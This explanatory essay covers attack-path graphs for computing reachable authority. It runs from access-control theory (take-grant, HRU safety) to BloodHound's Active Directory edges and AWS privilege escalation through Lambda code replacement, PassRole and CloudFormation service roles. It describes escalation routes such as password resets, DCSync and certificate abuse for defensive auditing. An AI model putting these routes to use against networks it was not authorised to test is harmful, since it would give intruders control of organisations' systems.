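# Attack-Path Graphs for Computing Reachable Authority, from Active Directory to AI Agents

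## Permission, authority and what a graph can compute

In an attack-path graph, points represent the accounts, machines, files and services in a computer network, and arrows show which of them can take control of which others. Security teams build these graphs to learn how far an intruder could get from one stolen account, or how many accounts could lead to a particular server. The best-known tools began with corporate Windows networks and now cover cloud platforms too. AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with an account's credentials. They raise the same questions, because whoever gains control of an agent can reach whatever the agent can.

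Suppose Dana, a technician at a small company, cannot open the payroll database. She can, however, edit a maintenance script in a shared folder. A service account named Backup runs that script every night, and Backup has permission to read and change the payroll. If Dana adds lines to the script that change the payroll, Backup will run them that night with its own access. An accurate list of people with access to the payroll would still not include her.

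Dana and Backup are principals. A principal is anything an administrator can grant permissions to, such as a user, role, machine, service account or agent. A permission is an action that a principal may perform directly on an object. Authority covers every effect a principal can cause, directly or through other principals and programs. Dana has no permission on the payroll database, but she has the authority to change it.

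A graph turns that difference into something a computer can work out. Each account, machine or resource becomes a node. A directed edge is an arrow from one node to another, and in an attack-path graph it means that control of the first node gives enough control of the second to continue from there. A path is a chain of edges, followed in the direction of the arrows. Suppose that Omar, at the help desk, can reset Dana's password. The graph then has three edges:

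Omar → Dana → Backup → payroll database

The transitive closure of a graph is the same graph with a direct edge added wherever a path exists. Here it has six edges, the original three plus Omar → Backup, Omar → payroll and Dana → payroll. An auditor wants to see those extra three, but no access list contains them. Omar's reachable authority is the set of nodes he can reach by following edges outward. A computer finds them by breadth-first search, which visits the starting node's neighbors, then their neighbors, until it finds no new nodes. The work grows only in proportion to the number of nodes and edges.

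### Two ways to get at a file

The distinction between permission and authority in this form comes from *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro's 2003 paper on access control. In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file, though his permissions have not changed. His authority depends on both the permissions (Alice can read the file and can talk to Bob) and Alice's behavior. If she stops forwarding the text, Bob loses that authority, again without any change in permissions.

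The same situation arises in ordinary software, without any Alice. In *Permity*, a mailing-list thread that Nicol (2026) started, Alan Karp described a web server whose home page is in a file that only the server and its administrator may read. The server shows that file to every visitor, but someone who looked only at the permissions would conclude that it was a good place for secrets.

Miller and Shapiro adapted their distinction from Bishop and Snyder's *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979), which separates two ways a user can get information. In a *de jure* transfer, the user acquires the direct right to read it. In a *de facto* transfer, the user gets the information, usually as a copy and with someone's help, but may never hold that right. In the paper's example, Abel has a right that lets him take over Baker's rights, so he takes Baker's right to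 read a file and then reads it, which is *de jure*. Charlie copies one of his files into a mailbox he shares with Baker, and Baker reads the copy, which is *de facto*. Abel can combine the two by taking Baker's right to read the mailbox and then reading what Charlie believes he is sending to Baker alone.

Bishop and Snyder point out that having a copy of a file is weaker than having access to it, because the copy may be incomplete and does not reflect later changes to the file. They use "authority" for the direct right, which Miller and Shapiro call "permission".

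### What permissions alone can settle

Whether Bob will ever read the password file depends on what Alice and every other program between him and the file will do, which nobody can predict in general. Miller and Shapiro instead compute a limit on what Bob could bring about, assuming that every program may do anything its permissions allow. They call this limit an arrangement-only bound because it uses only the arrangement of permissions. If Bob cannot reach the file under this assumption, he cannot reach it at all. If he can, whether he ever does still depends on how the programs actually behave.

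The assumption is correct for an account that an intruder has taken over, and it also suits the way most software runs. Miller and Shapiro use the standard Unix command for copying a file as an example. The user types two file names, and the program has to open those files itself, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. It therefore runs with all of the user's access, though the job involves only two files. A flaw in one such program puts the whole account at risk, which is a good reason for the nodes of an attack-path graph to be accounts and machines instead of individual programs.

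The bound can be far too loose. Miller and Shapiro show this with the Caretaker, a small program that David Redell described in 1974. Alice wants to let Bob use a service, Carol, and be able to withdraw that access later. She gives Bob access to a go-between that forwards his messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. Because Bob has access to the go-between and the go-between has access to Carol, an arrangement-only analysis must allow that the go-between might give Bob permanent access to Carol, even though it was written never to do so. A bare list of permissions errs the other way. It omits Bob from the people with access to Carol because he holds no permission on Carol, although he can use the service through the go-between.

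An analyst who has read the Caretaker's code can do better than either by taking into account the known behavior of some programs and assuming the worst of the rest. Miller and Shapiro call the result a partially behavioral bound. It is tighter, but only as good as the analyst's understanding of the programs. In *A Practical Formal Model for Safety Analysis in Capability-Based Systems*, Spiessens and Van Roy built a formal model of this sort that describes how each active party passes on information and access. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later used a small programming language to give exact definitions of the informal notions of permission, authority and their bounds.

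An attack-path graph approximates the arrangement-only bound on authority. It treats every node the intruder reaches as fully hostile and follows all of that node's edges. The path Dana → Backup → payroll is a "maybe" in Miller and Shapiro's sense, because Dana may be honest and someone may read the script before it runs.

The approximation is off in both directions, though. A strict arrangement-only bound would require an edge from every visitor to Karp's web server, because the server might do anything for anyone who sends it a request. In most networks, nearly everything would then connect to nearly everything else, making the graph useless. Tool builders draw an edge only where they know of a way for control to pass, so the graph includes some knowledge about behavior. The edge from Dana to Backup, for example, exists because Backup runs the script. When a graph has no path from one node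 to another, there may be no route, or the tool may not yet cover that kind of route. In the *Permity* thread, Miller listed the idea that authority is about reachability among the ways in which even specialists misstate the distinction. Reachability in a graph is an estimate of a limit on authority, and it is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for authority itself.

### The safety question

So far the permissions have been fixed. In a real system, people create files and grant and withdraw rights, so a principal who cannot access something today may be able to after ten such changes. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) states the problem in the form the field still uses. It describes a system by an access matrix, a table with a row for each active party (a "subject"), a column for each thing it might use (an "object"), and the subject's rights over the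 object in each cell. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command tests whether certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from the present table, could put a given right into a cell that did not already hold it. With a small addition to the commands, the same question can be asked about one particular object, such as whether a subject can ever acquire a given right to a given file.

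They proved that no algorithm can decide this for every system. Their proof builds a set of commands that simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject, ownership links the subjects in order, and the symbol written in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. One chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will. Even for some fixed sets of commands, no algorithm can separate the safe starting tables from the unsafe ones.

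Miller and Shapiro point out in a footnote that the theorem shows it is possible, and "depressingly easy", to design a set of rules for which the question of who might gain access to what is undecidable. People have often taken the theorem to mean that nobody can ever compute the answer, but Miller and Shapiro cite proofs that the question is decidable for at least three protection systems. Harrison and colleagues had already made a similar point by comparing their theorem with the fact that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, although it is possible to prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is unambiguous. They also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, though they thought such systems unrealistic. Forbidding the creation of new subjects and objects also makes safety decidable, but deciding it is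 still at least as hard in the worst case as solving NP-complete problems.

The misreading persisted until at least 2005, when Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, called it a myth that safety is undecidable wherever owners decide who may use their files. They gave an algorithm that decides safety for one of the earliest schemes of that kind, with a running time that grows as the cube of the input size.

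They also repeat a correction to the 1976 paper that Li and other colleagues had made in earlier work. Trusted subjects should stay in the table when it is tested for safety, because a subject who would never start a leak can still be an intermediate step in one. Harrison and colleagues had suggested deleting them before the test, since a trusted subject will not give rights away. A network auditor who removes trusted administrators from a graph to reduce clutter makes the same mistake, because this also removes every path that runs through an administrator, and those are often the paths that matter most.

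Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reports that Harrison and Ruzzo later studied systems in which rights only accumulate. In these systems, safety is decidable if each command tests for one right, but undecidable in general if a command may test for two. An ordinary graph edge, such as "whoever controls Dana controls Backup", is a rule with one test. Many real attacks need two or more facts to hold at once, which an ordinary edge cannot express. A tool that works with a fixed set of nodes avoids the undecidability, but it has to check those facts together and derive a single composite edge from them before the search begins.

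### The take-grant model

If the freedom to write any rules at all is what makes the question unanswerable, the obvious remedy is to fix the rules. The take-grant model does that. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, presents it as a response to the 1976 theorem. The state of the system is a directed graph whose edges carry labels for rights such as read and write, along with two special rights, take and grant. Two rules do most of the work:

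- **Take.** If X has the take right over Y, and Y has some right over Z, then X can acquire that right over Z.
- **Grant.** If X has the grant right over Y, and X has some right over Z, then X can give Y that right over Z.

X must be a subject, something that can act. Two further rules let a subject create new nodes and give up rights it holds.

Three nodes are enough to see the take rule work. Abel has the take right over Baker, and Baker has the right to read a file. One application of the rule adds an edge labeled "read" from Abel to the file. Now change the first edge so that Abel has only the grant right over Baker. Abel can give things to Baker, and it looks as though he can get nothing back. He can, if Baker helps:

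1. Abel creates a new object, with take and grant rights over it.
2. Abel grants Baker the grant right over the new object.
3. Baker grants the new object his own right to read the file.
4. Abel takes that right from the new object.

The right has moved against the direction of the grant edge. The same method works for take edges, so the direction of a take or grant edge doesn't matter between subjects who cooperate. This simplifies the safety question. In a graph made up only of subjects, Abel can acquire the right to read the file if and only if some subject already holds it and a chain of take and grant edges, pointing in either direction, connects that subject to Abel. Passive objects in the chain complicate the condition, because a file cannot do Baker's part in step 3, so the direction of the edges around it matters again. But the condition still concerns paths in the current graph.

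The algorithm searches the present graph once, in time proportional to the graph's size. It doesn't have to examine any of the infinitely many possible sequences of steps, including those that create new objects. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) published the first such method in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, the same year as the undecidability theorem for the access matrix. In *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop attributes the difference between the two results to the rules, since take-grant specifies exactly how rights can spread while the access matrix doesn't specify the commands. Bishop and Snyder added four rules to cover *de facto* transfers, in cases such as Charlie's mailbox, and the test remained linear.

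All this assumes that everyone cooperates, an assumption Bishop and Snyder call prudent but perhaps unrealistic. Snyder's analysis of theft comes closer to an attack. It assumes that nobody who initially holds the right will grant it to anyone. The thief can still succeed if he obtains the take right over one of the holders, because taking requires nothing of the victim. An edge in an attack-path graph closely resembles a take right. Dana needs no cooperation from Backup, and Omar can reset Dana's password without her consent. For the same reason, the arrows in an attack-path graph keep their direction, so Omar's power over Dana does not give her power over him.

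### Real edges and real data

A textbook chapter in *Access Control Systems* describes information flow in the take-grant model as a generalization of transitive closure, and the search in a modern tool would have been largely familiar to anyone who worked on these problems in 1979. The theorists lacked a set of edges that matched a working network. For example, no operating system in use has a right named "take". *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, concluded that the model could be used to examine existing systems for security flaws, given the proper extensions.

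Later tools supply many such extensions. BloodHound, which maps control in Microsoft's Active Directory, has separate edge types for resetting a password, adding a member to a group and many other ways of gaining control. Each type is a claim about how Windows behaves that someone had to discover and test. Many of them also represent a change of rights as a single edge. For example, a principal that is allowed to add members to a group can add itself and then use whatever the group can use, so BloodHound draws the edge without simulating the change. Miller and Shapiro observed more generally that what counts as authority at one level of a system serves as permission at the level above.

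The other addition is data, which a collector program gathers by reading the directory and querying machines for who has logged in. It loads the results into a database as a snapshot of the network at one time. A graph with tens of thousands of nodes then describes an actual company, and a search can return a route through named accounts and machines.

In exchange, the tools give up the guarantee. The take-grant theorems can give necessary and sufficient conditions because the model's few rules are the only ways rights can change. A network has no such closed list, because researchers keep finding new ways to pass from one account to another. The snapshot also goes out of date as people log in and out, and AI agents may acquire new rights in the middle of a task. A path in the graph is evidence that someone can check, but the absence of a path is reliable only to the extent that the list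 of edge types is complete and the data is current.

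## How Active Directory logins and permissions become edges

Active Directory is Microsoft's system for centrally managing an organization's Windows accounts and machines. It keeps a directory of users, computers and groups, checks logins and distributes settings to the machines. A domain is a set of these objects under common administration, and domain controllers are the servers that hold its database. Members of the Domain Admins group have full control of every object in the domain, so an intruder who joins that group can usually reach anything on the organization's Windows network.

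Kerberos, the protocol that handles logins, lets users log in once and then open files on many machines. When Alice types her password, her computer uses it to obtain a ticket-granting ticket from a domain controller and stores that ticket. When she opens a file on Bob's machine, her computer uses the stored ticket to get a service ticket for that machine. Bob's machine cannot use the service ticket to impersonate Alice anywhere else, but any program that obtains the ticket-granting ticket can request service tickets in her name.

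### The identity snowball

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) named the attack that exploits those stored tickets an "identity snowball". An intruder takes over one machine and collects the tickets of everyone logged in there. If any of those people administer other machines, the intruder takes over those machines too and repeats the process. The attack doesn't depend on a flaw in Kerberos, because any system that lets people log in only once has to trust their computers to act for them afterwards.

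Heat-ray was a Microsoft Research system that modeled this danger as a graph. The nodes were machines, accounts and security groups, and there were four relations:

- **Login:** from a machine to an account that has logged in to it.
- **Membership:** from an account to a group it belongs to.
- **Administration by an account:** from an account to a machine it administers.
- **Administration by a group:** from a group to a machine its members administer.

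In the paper's example, Alice has logged in to ALICE-DESKTOP. She is an administrator of ALICE-LAPTOP, and she belongs to the group HEATRAY-PROJECT, which has administrative rights on HEATRAY-TEST-PC.

ALICE-DESKTOP → ALICE → ALICE-LAPTOP

ALICE → HEATRAY-PROJECT → HEATRAY-TEST-PC

Suppose an intruder takes over ALICE-DESKTOP, perhaps through an infected attachment. Alice's ticket-granting ticket is in the machine's memory, so the intruder can act as Alice. She administers ALICE-LAPTOP, so the intruder can install software on it. Her ticket also carries her membership of HEATRAY-PROJECT, which is enough to take over HEATRAY-TEST-PC. If a colleague has logged in to the test machine, the intruder gains that account too and can repeat the process with it.

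If an administrator removes Alice from HEATRAY-PROJECT, the edge from ALICE to the group disappears, and a search from ALICE-DESKTOP no longer reaches HEATRAY-TEST-PC, though it still reaches the laptop. Each edge comes from a setting or habit that somebody could change, so Heat-ray could recommend edges to remove. In the organization the researchers studied, its recommendations cut by 96% the number of machines from which a large snowball could start.

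When Alice logs in to her desktop, the attack-path graph gets an edge from ALICE-DESKTOP to Alice, because whoever controls the desktop can act as her. This is the reverse of how people usually think of access, with the user having access to the computer. The edge is also unusual because it comes from the login rather than from an entry in a permission list.

A ticket disappears some time after its owner logs out, so an accurate login edge would come and go during the day. Dunagan and colleagues collected logins over a short period, such as a week, and ignored when each one occurred. They assumed the worst case, in which people keep returning to the same machines and an intruder only has to wait. Their login records came from the domain controllers that issue the tickets, so a compromised machine could not hide its own login edges.

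### From control paths to BloodHound

Heat-ray's graph treated the directory mainly as a source of group memberships. But every user, group and computer in Active Directory is also an object with an owner and a list of permissions that specify who may do what to it. In 2014, Bouillot and Gras brought these permissions into the graph in *Chemins de contrôle en environnement Active Directory* ("Control paths in an Active Directory environment"). They worked at ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, and wanted to find routes that audits of administrator groups and permission lists would miss.

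They drew an edge wherever one object has such complete control of another that no security barrier remains between them. Logins and group memberships qualified, as did the right to reset a password, change who belongs to a group or edit an object's permission list. They noted that some kinds of control take effect at once, while others take effect only when the target does something. For example, someone who can edit a group policy, a set of settings and scripts that Windows machines apply automatically, gains control only when a machine next applies it. This is a write-then-execute edge, like Dana's edge to Backup.

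One path they found ran from an ordinary-looking group to Domain Admins in five steps. The group could edit a group policy, which applied to a directory container that held several servers. Those servers belonged to a second group (machines can be group members, as people can), and that group could rewrite the permissions on Domain Admins. Anyone in the first group could therefore put a script in the policy, wait for a server to run it, and use the server's membership to take over the domain, but a list of Domain Admins' members would not show this path.

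Software can create such routes without any administrator planning them. Bouillot and Gras found that Microsoft's Exchange mail software had added a group with the right to rewrite the permissions on Domain Admins. Every Exchange server belonged to that group, so anyone who controlled one mail server could take over the domain. One working domain they studied had tens of thousands of nodes and several million relations, too many to trace by hand.

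Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder created BloodHound after trying to trace such routes by hand. They tested companies' defenses by breaking into their networks with permission. In SpecterOps' *10-Year BloodHound Anniversary Pt. 1* (2026), Schroeder recalled spending days or weeks assembling a chain of eight or ten steps. Robbins remembered that this had once been unnecessary, because the built-in administrator account often had the same password on every machine, so an intruder who controlled one machine controlled nearly all of them. Then Microsoft released LAPS, a tool that gives that account a different random password on each machine, and intruders had to find routes through people's accounts. A friend told Robbins that finding such routes was a basic problem in graph theory.

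Robbins, Vazarkar and Schroeder presented the approach in *Six Degrees of Domain Admin* at the DEF CON security conference in August 2016. In their example, Bob is an administrator of Steve's computer and Steve is an administrator of Mary's, so Bob is effectively an administrator of Mary's too. This depends on a login edge that the example leaves out, because Bob can use Steve's access only if Steve logs in to the computer Bob controls.

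The first BloodHound had three kinds of node (users, groups and computers) and three kinds of edge (membership, administration and sessions). This is almost exactly Heat-ray's model, with its two administrative relations merged. *Finding Our Path*, a later set of slides by Robbins, Vazarkar and Schroeder, lists both Heat-ray and the French work as prior work. Even this small model took weeks of argument, some of it, according to Schroeder, about the direction of the session edge.

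In May 2017, *BloodHound 1.3* (Robbins, 2017) announced seven new edge types based on object permissions and credited Gras and Bouillot with BloodHound's initial inspiration. A Windows permission list can contain entries that allow access and entries that deny it, and Windows reads them in a set order. BloodHound 1.3 used only the "allow" entries because its developers had seldom seen "deny" entries. SpecterOps, the company that now develops BloodHound, lists more than 50 types of Active Directory edge that an intruder can follow.

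### How control passes along an edge

A BloodHound edge always points in the direction of attack or privilege, according to SpecterOps' *About BloodHound Edges*. A membership edge points from the user to the group because the user gains whatever the group has. The table lists the main ways of gaining control, using "principal" to mean a user, group or computer.

| Edge | From | To | Precondition |
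|---|---|---|---|
| HasSession | Computer | User | The intruder has administrative access to the computer, and the user's login has left usable credentials there |
| ForceChangePassword | Principal | User | The principal may set a new password without knowing the old one |
| AddMember | Principal | Group | The principal may add members to the group |
| WriteDacl | Principal | Directory object | The principal may edit the object's permission list |
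| WriteOwner | Principal | Directory object | The principal may change the object's owner |
| AllowedToDelegate | User or computer | Computer | The source's settings name a service on the target |
| AllowedToAct | Principal | Computer | The target's settings name the source |
| ADCSESC1 | Principal | Domain | The principal can obtain a login certificate in someone else's name |
| DCSync | Principal | Domain | The principal holds two replication rights over the domain |

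BloodHound represents a login session as a HasSession edge. An administrator of a computer can read its memory, which may contain the passwords or tickets of people logged in there. SpecterOps cautions that a session makes credential theft possible but doesn't guarantee it. If security software protects the stored credentials, an intruder with administrator rights may still be able to act as the user by running a program inside the user's session.

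Whether a login creates a usable session edge depends on its type. Logging in to a machine's own desktop creates one, but opening a file on it remotely doesn't, because that is a network login and delivers only a service ticket. Dunagan and colleagues described administrators who logged in fully to a machine just to change one setting, when a remote management tool could have done it without exposing their credentials. Automated scripts were worse. If a powerful account logs in to every machine to update software, every machine has an edge to that account and the account has an edge back to every machine, so an intruder who takes over any one machine can take over all the rest.

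**Password resets.** In Windows, changing a password requires the current one but resetting it doesn't, so only the right to reset creates an edge. SpecterOps' *ForceChangePassword* lists the edge's target as a user. The intruder gains control by choosing the new password and logging in with it. This locks out the real user and may break a service that depends on the account, so people are more likely to notice a reset than a stolen ticket.

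**Group changes.** An intruder who can add members to a group can join it and get its access, but as Robbins points out, this gives the intruder no control over the existing members. Control of Domain Admins is valuable because of the access that membership gives. The intruder still doesn't know the existing members' passwords at that point.

**Rewriting permissions.** An intruder who can edit an object's permission list can add an entry that grants full control, even without the right to change anything else about the object. An intruder who can only change the object's owner needs one more step. Schroeder, Robbins and Christensen explain in their 2017 white paper, *An ACE Up the Sleeve*, that owners can always edit an object's permission list. The intruder therefore becomes the owner, edits the list and then uses the new entry. BloodHound represents the whole sequence as one edge because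 nothing outside the intruder's control can interrupt it.

Some rights cover several of these methods at once. GenericAll gives full control of an object. GenericWrite lets its holder change most of an object's settings, including the one that names a script to run when a user logs in. If an intruder changes that setting to their own script, the script runs with the user's access at the next login, so this is another write-then-execute edge.

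**Delegation.** A website may need to fetch a user's records from a database on another machine, with only that user's access. Delegation lets the website's account present itself to the database as the user, so an intruder who controls that account can choose which user to impersonate. SpecterOps' *AllowedToDelegate* describes the older form, in which the website's account has a list of the services it may access as any user. This restriction is weaker than it seems, because an intruder can substitute another service on the same machine in the final ticket and so move from a web service to the machine's files, as SpecterOps' *allowed to delegate* explains.

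In the newer form, a property of each target computer lists the accounts that may impersonate any domain user when connecting to that computer, according to SpecterOps' *write account restrictions*. Anyone who can edit this property can add an account they control and then connect to the computer as one of its administrators.

This second kind of delegation also shows how a graph can gain edges without any change to the network. In 2017, Schroeder and colleagues had no general way to take over a computer through permissions on its directory object. Resetting the computer's password would cut it off from the domain, so they left the problem for future research. In 2019, Elad Shamir showed that the delegation property provided a way, as Robbins and colleagues recount. Windows had offered this form of delegation since Windows Server 2012, so for about seven years an administrator could have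 granted someone that route and no tool could have displayed it.

### Facts that matter only together

An attacker can follow every edge in the table, and SpecterOps calls such edges traversable. BloodHound also stores many non-traversable edges, which record facts that aren't enough by themselves to let an attacker move from one node to the next. It leaves these out when it searches for paths.

DCSync relies on two rights over a domain that govern how its domain controllers copy changes from one another. BloodHound calls them GetChanges and GetChangesAll, and administrators can grant them to accounts that aren't domain controllers. A principal that holds both can request the domain's secrets from a domain controller as if it were another domain controller. It can then obtain the password hash of any account, as SpecterOps' *DCSync* describes. A hash is a scrambled form of the password, and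 Windows accepts it in place of the password for some kinds of login.

According to SpecterOps, an attacker can do nothing with GetChanges alone or with GetChangesAll alone. If BloodHound made each of them traversable, a search would report that anyone with one right could take over the domain, which is false. If it ignored them both, it would miss everyone who has the pair. BloodHound solves the problem in a stage called post-processing, after it has loaded the data and before anyone searches for paths. Where it finds both rights, it adds a traversable DCSync edge from the principal to the domain:

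GetChanges + GetChangesAll → DCSync

DCSync is a composite edge that requires two rights, which access-matrix theorists would have called a rule with two tests. An administrator can remove the edge by withdrawing either right. Bouillot and Gras had drawn an edge to the domain for the second right alone, which would give a false path for any principal that lacks the first.

Groups complicate this test. Suppose Lena belongs to one group with GetChanges and another with GetChangesAll. Neither group's rights are enough for DCSync on their own, but Lena can carry it out because Windows combines the rights of all her groups. A tool that looked for both rights on a single entry in the permission list, or even on a single group, would miss her. To catch such cases, a tool must work out all the rights each principal holds, including through nested groups, before it tests for the pair.

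Edges based on certificate services require combining more conditions. Windows can accept a digital certificate in place of a password, and a server called a certificate authority issues these certificates from templates. A template specifies who may request a certificate and what the certificate can be used for. Some templates also let the requester fill in the name of the account the certificate is for. If such a template issues certificates that are valid for logging in, a junior employee allowed to use it can request one in a domain administrator's name and log in as that administrator.

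For that route to work, the employee must have permission to request certificates from both the template and the authority, the authority must offer that template, the template must have the dangerous settings and not require a manager's approval, and the domain must trust the authority for logins. BloodHound records relations such as Enroll, PublishedTo and TrustedForNTAuth as non-traversable edges and represents the full combination with the composite edge ADCSESC1. SpecterOps lists nine more edges whose names begin with ADCSESC, for other weaknesses in how organizations issue or check certificates.

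Which edges count as traversable is a matter of judgment. Bouillot and Gras let control flow from a container to everything inside it, because objects usually inherit the container's permissions. They acknowledged that this could produce false results, since an object can block inheritance. SpecterOps classes its Contains edge as non-traversable, but it classes CanRDP, the right to open a remote desktop on a computer, as traversable. Remote desktop access doesn't by itself make someone an administrator, and following a HasSession edge out of that computer requires administrator rights. A path through CanRDP and then HasSession can therefore need a step that the graph doesn't show.

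### One path, edge by edge

Return to Omar at the help desk, who can reset Dana's password. In a fuller graph of the company, he gets that right through a group. Dana administers a server called FILES. An account called Sync logs in to FILES to run a program that copies changes from the directory into the personnel system, and an administrator has given it both replication rights for the purpose. BloodHound would draw this path:

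Omar → Help Desk → Dana → FILES → Sync → domain

1. **Omar → Help Desk (MemberOf).** When Omar logs in, Windows adds the group's identifier to his session. Whatever Help Desk may do, he may do, so an intruder with his account needs no further step.
2. **Help Desk → Dana (ForceChangePassword).** The group may reset Dana's password without knowing the current one. The intruder sets a new password and logs in as Dana.
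3. **Dana → FILES (AdminTo).** Dana is an administrator of the server, so the intruder can install programs on it and read its memory.
4. **FILES → Sync (HasSession).** Sync has a full login session on the server. The intruder uses the administrative access from step 3 to take Sync's credentials. If Sync has logged out and left nothing behind, the intruder has to wait for its next login.
5. **Sync → domain (DCSync).** Sync holds GetChanges and GetChangesAll, so a domain controller will send it the password hashes of every account, including those of the domain administrators.

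The help desk can take over the domain, though nobody at the company decided to allow this. Each permission involved had an ordinary purpose: help desks reset passwords, technicians administer servers, and a program that copies the directory needs to read it. Dunagan and colleagues blamed this kind of danger on an "aggregation of locally reasonable decisions" that large organizations had no tools to examine.

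The edges for steps 1, 2 and 5 come from group memberships and permission lists, which any domain account can read by default. The edges for steps 3 and 4 depend on who administers FILES and who has logged in to it, so a collector generally has to query that server. When BloodHound first appeared, an ordinary account could often get this information too. Microsoft has since restricted such queries, so an auditor who wants all five edges will usually need to run the collector with administrative access.

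## How AWS policies become escalation edges

Most of BloodHound's Active Directory edges come from settings that a collector can read directly, such as an object's permission list. Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides the same information among several policy documents, which a tool has to combine to determine whether one principal can take control of another.

### Users, roles and trust

An AWS account is a container for resources and the identities that use them, so it is closer to a Windows domain than to a personal login. A large organization may have hundreds of accounts, arranged in a hierarchy under one management account. The Identity and Access Management (IAM) service controls who may do what in each account.

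An IAM user is an identity with lasting credentials, such as a password or an access key. A role also has permissions, but AWS's *Identity and Access Management* defines it as an identity that provides temporary credentials. A principal "assumes" a role by asking AWS for these credentials, and can then act as the role. People assume roles to work in other accounts, and programs and AWS services run as roles.

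A policy is a list of statements that each allow or deny certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under conditions. An identity-based policy belongs to a user, group or role. A resource-based policy belongs to a resource, such as a storage bucket, and lists the principals who may use it. AWS refuses any request that no policy allows, and a single applicable "deny" overrides every "allow".

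Suppose Dana's company has moved its nightly job to AWS, where Backup is now a role. To assume that role, Dana normally needs her own policies to allow it and Backup's trust policy, a resource-based policy, to accept her. If both do, the graph gets an edge from Dana to Backup. Unlike a session edge in Active Directory, this edge doesn't depend on anyone having logged in, because Dana can request the role's credentials whenever she likes.

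Trust policies can accept more principals than their authors intended. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) explains that a policy that trusts a whole account may in practice trust every principal in it, including any created later.

### PMapper

PMapper, short for Principal Mapper, is an open-source tool that Erik Steringer wrote at the security consultancy NCC Group. Its nodes are users and roles, and an edge means that one principal can obtain credentials for another. It works in five steps:

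1. PMapper reads the account's users, roles, groups and policies.
2. A simulator on the auditor's own machine applies AWS's rules to those policies, to work out whether a given principal could perform a given action.
3. PMapper goes through the known ways of obtaining another principal's credentials, such as assuming a role or creating an access key for a user. It adds an edge wherever the simulator finds the necessary permissions.
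4. It marks as an administrator every principal that can effectively perform any action on any resource. This can include a principal that lacks the standard administrator policy but could give itself unlimited permissions.
5. When an auditor asks who can perform some action, PMapper checks each principal and then everyone that principal can reach.

The last step distinguishes PMapper from a permission checker. In an example from DEF CON's *Principal Mapper (PMapper)*, a user has no permission to read a stored file but can start a virtual machine with a role that has that permission. PMapper lists that user as able to read the file.

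*IAM-Deescalate*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, illustrates the graph with five principals. User A can assume role B. Role B can set a new password or create an access key for user C, and it can start a virtual machine that runs as role D. User E has no edges. C and D are administrators, so B can become an administrator in one step. Unit 42 calls B the only risky principal, but A also fits Unit 42's definition of risky because A can reach both administrators through B.

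The quality of such a graph depends on the simulator. Unit 42 tested PMapper on 31 principals, each with a different known way to gain more privilege, and it detected 24 of them. Unit 42's tool then closed those 24 routes by adding "deny" statements, and PMapper stopped reporting them. Another scanner, Cloudsplaining, evaluated each policy separately, so it didn't account for a deny in one policy cancelling an allow in another and still reported 14 routes that no longer worked.

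PMapper had similar bugs in its handling of groups. NCC Group's *Releases* lists a fix for the simulator leaving out policies attached to groups, and a later fix for it mishandling "deny" statements in those policies. The graph can miss an edge if the simulator omits an allow statement, or include a false path if it omits a deny.

### Changing what a role runs

Lambda is an AWS service that runs customers' code without requiring them to manage a server. Each piece of code is called a "function" and usually runs as a role. Suppose the company's nightly job is a function that runs as Backup. This time Dana can't assume Backup, but she maintains the function, so she has the `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode` permission, which lets her replace its code.

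This produces a write-then-execute edge, and control passes along it as follows:

1. An administrator created the function and chose Backup as its role. AWS checked at that point that the administrator was allowed to give Backup to a function.
2. Dana replaces the code. AWS checks that she may update this function, but it doesn't check whether she may use Backup.
3. The function runs that night. Lambda assumes Backup, as it always does, and makes the role's temporary credentials available to the code.
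4. Dana's code uses those credentials to change the payroll. It could also send them to her, so that she can act as Backup from her own computer until they expire.

The edge exists because AWS attaches the role to the function rather than to the code the administrator reviewed. Anyone who can change the code can therefore decide how Backup uses its permissions. Dana's script in the shared folder worked the same way.

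Permission to change code isn't always enough, though. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025), which announced a public catalog of AWS escalation routes, lists the other conditions. A function must exist and run as a role with permissions the intruder lacks. Something, such as a nightly schedule, must also run the function after the change. Otherwise, the intruder needs permission to start it. The catalog lists that larger set of permissions as a separate entry because some tools detect one version and miss the other.

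CloudFormation creates and changes AWS resources from a written template and manages them as a group called a "stack". It normally uses the permissions of whoever requested the change, but an administrator can give the stack a service role to use instead. Staff can then deploy approved systems through CloudFormation without permission to create the resources directly.

Once a stack has a service role, CloudFormation uses that role for every operation on the stack, no matter who requests it. AWS's *CloudFormation service role* warns that this can unintentionally escalate a user's permissions, and that nobody can remove the role from an existing stack. If Dana can update a stack whose role is allowed to create administrators, she can add a new administrator to the template and have CloudFormation create it without ever seeing the role's credentials.

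**Passing a role to something new.** Now suppose that no function runs as Backup, but Dana can create functions. She could write one and choose Backup as its role, but only if she has the `iam:PassRole` permission for Backup. AWS requires this separate permission so that people can't give a function any role they like. Backup must also trust the Lambda service and be in Dana's account. If these conditions hold and she can get the function to run, she has a route to Backup through a function that wasn't in the snapshot.

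AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* recommends against granting PassRole for all roles, because its holder could then pass any role in the account, including an administrator's. Passing a role is also hard to spot afterwards, because it is not a separate request and has no entry of its own in AWS's activity log. An investigator has to look for the entry that records the function's creation.

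AWS checks `iam:PassRole` when someone creates a resource with a role or assigns a different role to an existing resource. It doesn't check when someone edits the code that runs as that role. Removing Dana's permission would stop her from creating a function that runs as Backup, but she could still edit an existing one.

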